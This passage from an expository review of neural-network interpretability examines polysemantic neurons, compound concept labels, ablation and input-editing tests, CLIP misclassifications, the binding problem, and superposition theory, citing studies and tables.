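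Splitting a neuron by its inputs doesn't settle how many features it detects either. Bağcı and colleagues used DUNE to split neuron 543 in a small language model, Gemma 3 270M, into 24 subunits. The neuron responds to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Yet a single description of the whole neuron had already scored 0.93 on a test of how well it predicts when the neuron is active. Either the description was broad enough to cover most of the 24 subunits, or the clustering divided the neuron more finely than is needed to explain its behaviour.

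Text allows a direct test for one kind of shared pattern, the form of a word. A neuron that fires for both lenders and riversides may just be responding to the word "bank". In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) compared pairs of sentences that used the same word with different meanings, or different words with the same meaning. They used 407 ambiguous words and nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

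In every model, activations were more similar when the word was the same than when the meaning was the same. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word and 0.076 for the same meaning. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa also selected neurons that respond reliably to one word, without using information about its meaning. Of these neurons, 67 percent responded about equally to both meanings, and only 0.1 percent clearly distinguished them.

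These neurons are like a rail detector that fires for both cradles and buses. The feature is simple and looks like a mixture only when the examples are sorted by meaning. According to *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), splitting words into fragments before a model processes them can also lead one activation to carry several meanings.

However, word form accounts for only part of the mixing. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard measure of polysemanticity for word form, about 10 percent of the GPT-2 neurons that the measure had flagged no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this a lower bound because the correction covered only the 50 clearest word detectors for each word.

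## Do these neurons affect what the network predicts?

A neuron can match its formula well and still have little influence on the network's prediction, because later layers may give it little weight. Researchers have looked for influence by comparing neurons' IoU with the network's accuracy, editing inputs to switch a neuron on or off, and removing neurons, which is the only one of these methods that changes the neurons directly.

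### Accuracy when a neuron fires

For each unit in their scene classifier, Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs where the unit fires. The network tended to be more accurate when better-described units were active. With formulas of up to ten concepts, the correlation between IoU and accuracy was r = 0.31, so IoU accounts for about 10 percent of the variation in accuracy between units. The correlation was weaker with shorter formulas.

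This calculation leaves out the unit's outgoing weights, so a unit that the final layer ignored could show the same correlation. The correlation may come from the photographs instead. A clearly visible bathtub makes a bathroom easier to recognise, and it also makes a unit's firing region easier to match to the annotator's outline. Units that fire on such photographs would have high IoU and high accuracy even without contributing to the prediction.

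### Neurons that follow word rules

Mu and Andreas found the opposite pattern in their text network, which was trained on the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a set of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise and a hypothesis, and the network classifies whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). If the premise is that a woman is riding a bike, "a woman is outdoors on a bike" is close to entailment, "a woman is asleep" is a contradiction, and "a woman is riding to work" is neutral.

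They examined the 1,024 neurons in the last layer before the answer. The available concepts were common words and parts of speech in either sentence, and the proportion of words the two sentences share. Many of the resulting formulas amount to simple rules. The weights in the table connect each neuron to the three answers, and a positive weight means the neuron supports that answer when it fires.

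| Neuron | Main condition in its formula | IoU | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | "nobody" in the hypothesis | 0.465 | −0.117 | −0.053 | 0.047 |
| 15 | "eating", "sitting" or "sleeping" in the hypothesis | 0.239 | −0.083 | −0.059 | 0.086 |
| 133 | words related to "couch" or being indoors in the hypothesis | 0.202 | −0.125 | −0.024 | 0.088 |
| 870 | "man" in the premise but not in the hypothesis | 0.123 | −0.046 | −0.021 | 0.040 |
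| 99 | more than 75 percent of words in common | 0.118 | 0.043 | −0.029 | −0.021 |

Neuron 870 needs a compound description because its rule compares the premise with the hypothesis. The word "man" in the premise is little help in predicting the answer unless one also knows whether the hypothesis mentions a man.

Such rules often give the right answer on SNLI, where "nobody" and "sleeping" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction. But no single word can determine how two sentences are related. A hypothesis that a man is sleeping contradicts a premise that he is jogging but follows from a premise that he is napping.

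With formulas of up to three concepts, the correlation between IoU and accuracy was −0.60, so the network was less accurate when neurons that closely matched their formulas were active. Mu and Andreas attribute the change of sign to the concepts used in the search. The image vocabulary is mostly objects and scenes relevant to classifying a scene. The text vocabulary can only express rules too simple for the task, so a neuron that closely matches one of them is probably relying on a shortcut. The negative correlation is weaker with longer formulas, which can describe more complicated behaviour.

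This explanation is plausible, but a high IoU in the text network doesn't always indicate a clear shortcut. Neuron 473 has an IoU of 0.586, higher than any neuron in the table, yet Mu and Andreas caption it "unclear". Its formula holds for most pairs whose premise contains a noun, except some whose hypothesis contains words such as "sleeping" or "nobody". Unlike the image units, text neurons have no percentile cut-off, so some fire on far more pairs than others. A broad formula can therefore score well for a neuron that fires on most pairs.

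### Editing photographs and sentences

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to change predictions. They found the neurons with the largest weights for a given class, then chose an edit to the input that should switch one of them on or off. They call the edited inputs "copy-paste" adversarial examples to distinguish them from standard ones, whose changes are too small for people to notice.

One of the units that contribute most to the class "swimming hole" fires for water that is not blue, as unit 483 does. When Mu and Andreas made the water in a photograph of a swimming hole blue, the prediction changed to "grotto". They tested several networks, including AlexNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and the ResNet-18 they had examined, and the prediction changed in the same way in several of them. They suggest that the networks all learned the same bias from their shared training data.

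Another unit contributes to the prediction "clean room" and also fires for ice and igloos. Pasting an igloo into a photograph of a corridor changed ResNet-18's prediction to "clean room", but didn't have this effect on the other networks, so the association seems to be specific to ResNet-18.

Mu and Andreas varied the size and position of the pasted object in three photographs. When the object was too small, the network usually kept its original prediction. Larger patches of the igloo produced the intended prediction quite reliably. A cradle pasted into a street was meant to produce "fire escape" but did so less consistently. Cradle and fire escape are both in the formula of unit 102, the rail detector, so this edit may depend on whether the rails are large enough to detect. Laundry machines on a forest path were meant to produce "viaduct" but sometimes produced "aqueduct". These examples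 show that such edits can work, but the paper gives no success rate over a larger set of photographs.

In the sentence edits, the correct answer changes but the network gets the new pair wrong.

| Target neuron | Edit | Correct answer | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 ("nobody") | "Nobody but" added to a hypothesis that the ladies are cooking | entailment, then neutral | entailment, then contradiction |
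| 133 (couch words) | "near a couch" added to a hypothesis about women at a table | entailment, then neutral | entailment, then contradiction |
| 15 ("sitting") | a woman no longer reaches into a golf hole in the premise; the hypothesis is that she is sitting | contradiction, then neutral | contradiction both times |
| 941 ("inside") | people sit in a pool instead of a station in the premise; the hypothesis is that they are inside | entailment, then neutral | entailment both times |

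The first two edits are stronger evidence than the last two. Adding "nobody" or "couch" moved the network's answer in the direction that the neuron's weights predict. In the edits for neurons 15 and 941, the answer stayed the same. This could be because the neuron kept firing on the unchanged hypothesis, or because the network did not respond to the change in the premise.

### Why an edit doesn't isolate one neuron

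Turning water blue changes the input to every unit in the network. The unit for non-blue water may switch off, but other units may respond to blue water, caves, or an unnatural colour, and any of them could cause the shift to "grotto". The edit also works in other networks, which makes it more likely that other units are involved, because those networks don't contain the targeted unit. They may have a similar unit, or the edit may work through something else.

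Editing can also introduce unintended changes. *LINE* (2026) uses an image generator to remove a labelled object from a photograph and then measures the neuron's activation. The generator sometimes leaves the object in place or adds visual artefacts, so an unexpected result could mean either that the label is wrong or that the edit was flawed.

For a unit in the last layer before the answer, a simple calculation would help. The score for each class is a weighted sum of the units' activations, averaged over the image, plus a constant. An edit therefore changes the lead of "grotto" over "swimming hole" by

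sum over all units of (weight for grotto − weight for swimming hole) × (activation after the edit − activation before)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the unit for non-blue water falls from 1.5 to 0.5 and that its weight is 0.2 lower for "grotto" than for "swimming hole". This drop adds 0.2 to the lead of "grotto" over "swimming hole". If the lead grows by 1.0 in total, the other 511 units contribute the remaining 0.8. Mu and Andreas report the changed predictions but not this breakdown, and they caution that neuron-level explanations alone can't "establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions".

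### Removing units

Researchers usually remove a unit by setting its output to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. Bau and colleagues did this to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, one at a time, and measured how well the network could still tell each scene class from all the others. The four units whose removal most impaired recognition of "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers then removed groups of units. Guessing would give 50 percent in the second column of the table and 0.27 percent in the third.

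| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resort against other scenes | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important for ski resort | 64.0% | – |
| 20 most important for ski resort | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resort | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing four units eliminated more than half of the network's advantage over guessing on ski resorts, and removing 20 eliminated nearly all of it. The 20 units were also almost sufficient on their own. Results were similar on average across all 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0 percent, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by 3.6 percentage points. Bau and colleagues ranked the units on training images and tested the groups on other images, so the result isn't an artefact of using the same images for both.

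Units that were among the four most important for many classes also tended to match concepts better. There are 365 classes and 512 units, so the average unit is in the top four for nearly three classes. A tree detector can help identify ski resorts, parks and forest paths, which may explain why a widely used unit often corresponds to an ordinary object.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) found that removing a single unit can greatly lower accuracy on particular classes. Removing one AlexNet unit that responds to beds lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Overall accuracy barely changes because a 23-point drop in one of 365 classes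 lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

Zhou and colleagues were responding to a study that questioned whether highly selective units matter, having found that removing units tuned to one class did no more damage to overall accuracy than removing others. They confirmed this, but also found that removing units with a higher IoU did less damage to overall accuracy and more damage to accuracy on the class most affected by the removal.

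The classes damaged by removing units matched what those units respond to. This match matters because the largest of 365 changes will usually look substantial, even if removing a unit only alters a few borderline predictions. A class lost about 28 points on average when its five most important units were removed, but removing random groups of units had almost no effect.

Most of these experiments select units by importance and then look up their labels, but selecting units by label tests the description more directly. Bau and colleagues did this with a generative network that produces pictures of churches. They removed the 20 units that best matched trees, which reduced the area of trees by 53.3 percent and left other objects intact. Where trees had blocked the view, the network drew walls and windows. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings but hardly ever to trees or the sky,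 so a unit's effect also depends on activity in the rest of the network.

None of these removal experiments used compound formulas, and Mu and Andreas didn't remove units 483 or 314. Removing either unit would be easy, because no later layer could respond to the change. Each class score would fall by exactly the unit's average activation multiplied by its weight for that class. Comparing the changes on castles, bathrooms and operating rooms would show whether unit 314 helps the network recognize all three.

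### Where removal misleads

If removing a unit has only a small effect, that doesn't prove the unit is unimportant, since other neurons may carry the same information. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) argues that removing all 37 airplane units from a ResNet would probably only slightly reduce its ability to detect airplanes. This is only a prediction, but an experiment on a medical classifier suggests the same thing.

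In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) examined a VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma, a skin cancer, from other skin conditions. They removed 40 of its 512 penultimate neurons, which they had labelled as responding to irrelevant features such as red skin, rulers and plasters. Accuracy on melanoma images without these features rose slightly, but adding a red tint to the images still reduced accuracy on the other conditions by more than 20 percent. Only retraining made the network much less sensitive to such features. The labels on the removed neurons may have been right, but the network could still use redness without those neurons.

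*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced the MILAN method, reports that deleting neurons sensitive to text in images made a classifier more robust to text that gave a misleading clue to the class.

Later layers can also compensate for a missing neuron, an effect researchers call self-repair. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) measured this in CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the caption whose vector is closest to the image's vector. When they replaced the outputs of every neuron in one layer with average values, CLIP still classified 52.3 percent of ImageNet images correctly. When they replaced only what those neurons contribute through the later attention heads, which combine information from different parts of the image, accuracy fell to 29.6 percent. This smaller intervention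 reduced accuracy more because the later layers could not compensate for it.

A large effect from setting a neuron to zero can also be misleading, because the neuron may rarely take that value in normal use. The damage may then come from giving the next layer an unusual input instead of from losing information. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), 12 neurons chosen for their strong effect when set to zero passed the usual comparison with random neurons, but replacing their values with values from other questions had almost no effect. If the neurons had carried information specific to the original question, the replacement should have had a larger effect.

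*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same point with an example from neuroscience. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts singing immediately, but the bird recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The immediate disruption occurs partly because silencing the region disturbs the circuits that receive its signals. Similarly, removing a neuron can change a network's answer without revealing what the neuron contributes. To test whether unit 483 specifically supplies "water that is not blue", one would need to predict which classes the network should recognize less well without it, on which images, and which classes should be unaffected.

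### Removing neurons that respond to several things

If a neuron responds to several things, changing it should affect all of them. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) tested this in an audio model by setting to zero 26 neurons that respond to both classical music and jazz. This changed the model's genre predictions more than setting 26 random neurons to zero. Accuracy on country and pop improved, so the neurons also influenced genres outside their description.

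Ait Hou and Hwa compared language-model neurons that are selective for one of an ambiguous word's two meanings with neurons that respond to both. They removed neurons by replacing their outputs with averages, then measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. In GPT-2, removing neurons selective for one meaning raised perplexity by 0.55 on sentences with that meaning and lowered it by 0.10 on sentences with the other. Removing the same number of neurons that respond to both lowered perplexity by only 0.07 on the first set of sentences and raised it by only 0.17 on the second. A neuron that responds to both meanings therefore gives little control over either one separately.

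Removing selective neurons changes the output more than removing a matched group does, but the difference is smaller in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, the change was three to five times as large. At 12 to 13 billion parameters, it was only 1.2 to 2.1 times as large. The absolute changes were small at every model size.

A neuron's measured effect also depends on whether it is switched off or amplified. *Signal in the Noise* (2025) reports that language-model neurons connected to more features generally affect the output more, except for a few connected to over 500 features. Switching these off did less than switching off neurons with fewer features, but amplifying them often had a far larger effect.

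### Predicting errors from mixed concepts

If one neuron supports two unrelated concepts, an image of one might push the network towards predicting the other. Gandelsman and colleagues used this idea to produce images that CLIP misclassifies. They found that each neuron's contribution through the later attention heads is significant for less than 2 percent of images. This contribution points in roughly one direction in the space that images and captions share, so they could describe the direction as a weighted sum of word vectors. For neuron 2914, the words with the largest weights include "yacht" and "cabriolet".

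*Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) splits such contributions further, by attention head. Neuron 624 of another CLIP model contributes most on images of butterflies, but its contribution through one particular head is largest for clothing with butterflies on it. Here the compound concept appears only in the contribution through that head, which comes later in the network than the neuron.

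To generate errors, Gandelsman and colleagues chose a correct class and a wrong one, such as dog and deer, and followed these steps:

1. They selected the 100 neurons that do most to separate the two classes.
2. They collected the 25 words with the highest scores in those neurons' descriptions.
3. A language model wrote scenes that combined the correct class with some of these words and left out the wrong class.
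4. An image generator turned the scenes into 100 pictures, and the researchers discarded those that lacked the correct object or showed the wrong one.

The table gives the number of pictures per 100 that CLIP misclassified, averaged over three runs of each experiment, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Correct class, wrong class | Words from the selected neurons | Words from random neurons | Words closest to the wrong class |
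|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, deer | 22.7 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.5) | 3.3 (0.9) |
| Bird, frog | 8.0 (4.5) | 0.3 (0.5) | 5.0 (2.9) |
| Ship, automobile | 7.0 (4.5) | 1.3 (1.9) | 1.3 (0.9) |
| Ship, truck | 5.7 (0.9) | 0.0 (0.0) | 0.0 (0.0) |
| Horse, automobile | 5.3 (1.9) | 1.0 (1.4) | 1.0 (1.4) |

The neuron descriptions predict errors better than either alternative, which is good evidence that the mixtures they describe affect CLIP's answers. The results are clearest for dogs and for ships mistaken for trucks. For birds, the difference between using the descriptions and using words that are simply close to "frog" is small compared with the variation between runs. CLIP also classified most of the pictures correctly, so sharing neurons makes an error more likely but not certain. As with the copy-paste edits, the pictures affect many neurons at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of them caused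 an error.

In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) used sparse-autoencoder latents, units that a second network derives from a layer's activations, to search for errors in CLIP. They flagged a latent if it contributed much more to a confident wrong answer than it normally does to correct answers for that class. They found over 220 failure cases this way, some involving compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat". Others involved writing in the image, misleading background features, or words with two meanings, such as "crane".

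Errors can also arise when several concepts appear together. The SemanticLens paper reports that a ResNet-50 uses neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people when it classifies oxen. The researchers tested the network on generated pictures that contained these things but no ox. When the pictures contained only one of the three, real ox photographs scored higher for "ox" in over 98 percent of comparisons. When they contained all three, that figure fell to 91 percent, and "ox" was among the network's five most likely answers for more than half of the pictures. The final layer adds up the contributions of separate neurons, so this can happen without any single neuron detecting the whole combination.

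## Is a compound concept held by one neuron or spread over many?

A network can recognise a combination without having a neuron for it. The ox classifier combined its neurons for palm trees, carts and people only in the final layer, by adding up their contributions. Networks may also have neurons for whole combinations, but each such neuron uses some of the network's limited capacity.

### Counting the neurons

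Suppose a layer has to represent 100 kinds of object in 10 colours. With one neuron for each colour and one for each kind of object, it needs 110 neurons, and the "purple" and "cube" neurons both fire for a purple cube. With one neuron for every combination of colour and object, it needs 1,000. Adding five materials raises the first total to 115 and the second to 5,000.

Researchers call a code local if each item has its own neuron, and distributed if several neurons represent an item together. The distinction is older than deep learning, and Barez and colleagues cite Hinton's 1986 work on distributed representations.

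Separate neurons also make it easier to represent unfamiliar combinations. A layer with neurons for "purple" and "cube" can represent a purple cube even if the training images never included one, whereas a single neuron for purple cubes would have had no examples to learn from.

### Which colour belongs to which shape?

The code that needs fewer neurons has a drawback when a scene contains several objects. The table shows which neurons fire for two scenes that differ only in how the colours and shapes are paired.

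| Neuron | Red cube and blue sphere | Blue cube and red sphere |
|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 1 |
| blue | 1 | 1 |
| cube | 1 | 1 |
| sphere | 1 | 1 |
| red cube | 1 | 0 |
| blue sphere | 1 | 0 |
| blue cube | 0 | 1 |
| red sphere | 0 | 1 |

The first four neurons respond identically to both scenes, so a later layer that received only their outputs could not distinguish the scenes. Neuroscientists and psychologists call this the binding problem, and it gets much worse with more objects. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, generated images with 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. Specifying which coloured shapes are present in one of their test images takes 39.9 bits of information, of which a list of the colours and shapes provides only 7.0. The other 32.9 bits correspond to about 8 billion possible sets of objects.

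Convolutional layers preserve some information about which features belong together, because each unit has an activation map showing where in the image it responds. If the units for "red" and "cube" fire at the same position, they are probably responding to the same object. The network loses this information when it averages each map over the whole image, as ResNet-18 does before its final layer.

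This makes units like unit 483, which fires on water that is not blue, useful to a network. If the final layer received only the averaged outputs of a water unit and a blue unit, a brown lake under a blue sky could give it the same input as a blue lake under a grey sky. A unit that combines water and colour at each position, before the averaging, distinguishes the two lakes.

### Composition and superposition

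Olah (2023) argues in an informal note, *Distributed Representations*, that the word "distributed" covers two different strategies. In composition, neurons stand for independent features, such as colours and shapes, that combine to describe an object. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern of activity that overlaps with those of other features. Olah builds on examples from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, and these examples can be worked out for four colours and four shapes.

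| Code | Neurons needed for 16 coloured shapes | What one neuron responds to | Two objects at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron per pair | 16 | one coloured shape | both are clear |
| Composition | 8 | one colour or one shape | the pairing is ambiguous |
| Dense superposition | 4 | half of the coloured shapes, with no common feature | the patterns merge |

The last code works like binary numbers, where four digits are enough for 16 values. Olah also describes a mixture in which neurons A and B together represent green and neurons D and E together represent square. Each neuron helps represent several colours or several shapes, but any colour can still be combined with any shape.

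Composition and superposition compete for the same patterns of activity. A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, the layer needs 2ⁿ patterns to tell the combinations apart, so it can represent at most m such features. If only one feature occurs at a time, it can represent 2ᵐ. Real features fall between these extremes. Most are absent from most images, so many combinations hardly ever occur, and a network can use their patterns to represent other features.

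Neurons for pairs let a later neuron make distinctions that it couldn't make from separate colour and shape neurons, an advantage that a count of neurons doesn't measure. For example, a later neuron might need to respond to black circles and white triangles, but not to black triangles or white circles. With pair neurons as inputs, it needs only two positive weights, one for each wanted pair. With separate inputs for colours and shapes, no choice of weights works. The weights for the two wanted objects add up to black + white + circle + triangle, which is also the total for the two unwanted ones, so the wanted objects can't both be above a cut-off while the unwanted ones are both below it.

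Elhage and colleagues made the best-known argument for superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using small networks with fewer hidden neurons than input features. They argue that overlapping features cause errors only when they occur together. If features are rare, these errors are rare too, and the layer gains by representing more features. In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), Hänni, Mendel and colleagues credit them with the first toy models that reach a low error using superposition.

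For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. Taking the dot product of the layer's activity with a feature's direction, then applying ReLU, detects that feature.

| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, it can be recovered exactly, because its overlap with the others is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, both are weaker but still identifiable. When all three are present, their directions cancel and none of them can be detected in the layer.

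### Several filters for one concept

Network Dissection starts from a unit and looks for its concept, whereas Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, started from a concept and tested how many units it takes to find it. They studied the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, using the Broden concepts that have outlines and the same cut-off for firing as Mu and Andreas. For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi fitted a weight for every unit, added up the weights of the units firing at a position, and labelled the position with the concept if the total was positive. They measured the IoU on images they had not used for fitting.

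Weighted combinations of units did better on average than the best single unit, and up to four times better for some colours. Outlining a material or a part worked best with about 8 units, an object with about 16, and a colour with about 128. For deciding only whether an image contained the concept, performance stopped improving by about 50 units for most categories and by about 15 for scenes. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) later adopted 16 units as the standard sparse version of the method.

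The result for colours is relevant to unit 483. Colours are among the simplest concepts in Broden, yet outlining one well takes half the units in this layer. A separate "blue" unit near the output would do little to help a network name objects, so units that respond to colour there may usually mix it with something else.

Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights themselves, so these results show what information is available in the layer, not that AlexNet itself uses 16 units to recognise an object. The IoU is also generous, because it includes only images that contain the concept, so a combination isn't penalised for firing on unrelated images. But single units were scored the same way and still did worse.

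Phrases in language models are closer to compound concepts. To detect "hot dog", a model has to recognise "dog" and that the previous word was "hot", because neither word alone has the phrase's meaning. According to Hänni and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) that small sets of neurons represent some two-word phrases that no individual neuron represents. Phrases suit superposition well because there are very many of them and very few occur at any given point in a text.

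By contrast, some single neurons in CLIP seem to represent a broad concept. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes neurons that respond to a subject in more than one form. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) cites one that responds to pictures of spiders and to the written name "Spider-Man" as a case of overlapping features. This is weak evidence for superposition, because spiders and Spider-Man are related, and the neuron could just as well represent one subject, joined by OR across pictures and text.

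### How image-text models bind colour to objects

CLIP often fails to match colours with objects. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave CLIP images of two objects and, for each image, a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. They also trained linear probes, which classify using weighted sums, to read a named object's attribute from either the image vector or the caption vector alone. The probes' training data excluded the attribute-object pairs used for testing.

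| Images | Correct caption chosen | Attribute read from image vector | Attribute read from caption vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (simple shapes) | 56% | 96% | 100% |
| PUG:SPAR (animals) | 51% | 99% | 99% |
| PUG:SPARE (animals, attributes independent of position) | 50% | 95% | 100% |

CLIP chooses almost at random between the correct caption and a swapped one, although its image and caption vectors each contain the pairing. Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of vectors encode the pairing in ways that don't match. A single linear transformation of the caption vectors, trained with swapped captions as wrong answers, made CLIP much better at choosing the correct caption.

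The paper's chance levels of 12 or 25 percent make the probe scores look more impressive than they are. Anyone who knows which two colours are in a scene can guess the colour of the cube correctly half the time. Koishigarina and colleagues trained a control version of CLIP to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and probes still scored 66 percent on its image vectors and 85 percent on its caption vectors. The real CLIP does clearly better than the control on images but only slightly better on captions.

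Misplaced colours also occur when an image has only one object. *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP usually names the background's colour correctly. When the background is grey, black or white and the object is coloured, however, CLIP is correct only 5 percent of the time, instead giving the object's colour.

Huang and colleagues measured how the network DINOv2 encodes the pairing. DINOv2 divides an image into patches and computes a vector, called a token, for each patch, plus one summary token for the whole image. Their measure, binding information, is how much a representation reduces the uncertainty about which coloured shapes are present. They estimated it from the errors of several kinds of probe.

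| Representation | Probe | Share of binding information recovered | Share recovered beyond what the colours and shapes alone supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary token | linear | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Summary token | quadratic | 44.9% | 37.9% |
| Summary token | four-layer network | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patch tokens | attention, then quadratic | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A quadratic probe can multiply two values in the summary token. The product of a "red" signal and a "cube" signal is large only if both signals are, so multiplication works like AND. Huang and colleagues also tried a restricted version, with one set of weights for each colour and one for each shape. It lost only 2.4 bits compared with the unrestricted probe, so most of the pairing information in the summary token fits this colour-by-shape form.

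The linear result is the most informative about single neurons. If the summary token had one value that was high for red cubes, another for blue spheres and so on, a linear probe could put its weight on the right value. The linear probe recovers almost nothing beyond the list of colours and shapes, so dedicated values for pairs must be rare or absent in that token. The patch tokens keep nearly all the pairing, and the probe usually attended most to the patch containing the object in question. Position therefore encodes much of the pairing, as in a convolutional layer.

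Koishigarina and colleagues found that linear probes did far better on CLIP, but their scenes had two objects instead of 18. Huang and colleagues used a simpler version of the coloured-shape images, with up to seven colours and seven shapes, and found that the share of binding information in CLIP falls as colours and shapes are added.

*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, has separate codes for colour and shape or a separate code for each combination. The researchers showed it four letter shapes in four colours, one object at a time, and measured how similar its internal vectors were for each pair of objects. If colour and shape have separate codes, a red T should be somewhat similar to a green T. If each combination has its own code, a red T should be no more similar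 to a green T than to a green L. The measured similarities correlated at 0.93 with the first pattern and 0.63 with the second.

If objects that share one of two features count as half similar, a purely compositional code would itself have a correlation of 0.63 with the second pattern. The 0.63 is therefore not evidence of a partial code for combinations. However, the comparison covers whole vectors, so a few neurons for particular combinations would hardly change the correlation.

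In crowded scenes, the model attended mainly to objects that shared a colour or shape with the target, as expected if their codes overlap. Haputhanthri and colleagues then trained the model to state the position, shape and colour of one object after another before answering. It could then find targets whose combinations of colour and shape had not been targets in training, even in scenes with many more targets than the training scenes. A version trained to answer immediately didn't generalise this way, and its accuracy on a counting task fell to zero when scenes contained more objects than in training. Attending to one object at a time makes neurons for pairs of colour and shape unnecessary, because "red" and "cube" are ambiguous only when other objects are represented at the same time.

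### Computing many ANDs with few neurons

The toy models of Elhage and colleagues store features but compute almost nothing with them. Hänni and colleagues asked whether a layer can also compute combinations in superposition. Their test problem, Universal AND, is to compute the AND of every pair of m features that are each on or off. The obvious solution gives each pair its own neuron with a bias of −1, which takes 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

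Their solution connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. The neuron fires if at least two features in its subset are on. A later layer detects whether red and cube are both on by averaging the neurons that have both in their subsets. The following table uses three such neurons with invented subsets.

| Features on | Neuron with red, cube, grass | Neuron with red, cube, wheel | Neuron with red, cube, snow | Average |
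|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| red and cube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red and grass | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| red, cube and grass | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

The first neuron alone can't distinguish a red cube from something red on grass, but the average of all three neurons can, because the other two don't respond to grass. Errors shrink as more neurons contribute to the average, but they stay small only if few features are active at once.

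Hänni and colleagues connect each of m features to each of d neurons with probability log²m / √d. A pair of features then shares about log⁴m neurons and can be read out with an error of at most about log⁴m / √d. For a fixed error and a fixed number of active features, the required width grows only as log⁸m, while the number of pairs grows as m². If the input features are themselves in superposition, the layer needs about √m neurons, apart from logarithmic factors. A deep network that computes many successive logical steps, with extra layers to remove accumulated errors, needs a width of about m^(2/3).

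These results concern very large m. Even ignoring constants and the error tolerance, log⁸m exceeds the number of pairs until m reaches about 10,000. Below that, the formula doesn't guarantee any saving, although smaller networks may do better than the guarantee.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derived a lower bound on the number of neurons needed to compute many ANDs. A network that outputs a list of k ANDs needs different weights for each possible list, so the weights must contain enough information to specify the list. This takes at least on the order of k log k bits. A layer with n neurons has about n² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(k log k).

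A network with n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 512 neurons, n²/log n is about 29,000, but the constant factor is unknown, so only the growth rate is reliable. Adler and Shavit give a construction that comes close to this limit, computing k features with about √k log k neurons. The number of features that n neurons can store, without computing them, can grow exponentially with n.

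The two papers' bounds are compatible because they count different things. Hänni and colleagues make the AND of every pair available for a later layer to read, but don't count the weights needed to read it. Adler and Shavit require the network to produce the chosen ANDs itself.

Adler and Shavit also use a different construction, which assigns a random set of neurons to each AND and connects both of its inputs to that set. They call these sets output channels. Output channels work best when each feature takes part in few ANDs. For features that take part in many, it is more efficient to give each feature its own set and read an AND from the neurons that two sets share.

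In this theory, an AND means that two features are both present somewhere in the input. It solves the binding problem only if both features come from the same place, as they do when a convolutional unit computes the AND separately at each position.

### What trained networks learn

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit checked whether training alone produces the design. They trained a small network with 16 on-off inputs, one layer of 16 neurons and a single output. It learned to answer "true" when both inputs in at least one of eight pairs were on.

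The trained network spreads each AND over several neurons. For inputs 3 and 11, these are neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The network also uses neuron 4 for three other pairs, so this neuron responds about equally to inputs 3 and 11, which form a pair, and to inputs 3 and 4, which don't. The network can still distinguish the two cases because inputs 3 and 11 share positive weights on six neurons, while 3 and 4 share them only on neurons 0 and 4. Inputs 3 and 4 also strongly activate another neuron that counts against "true".

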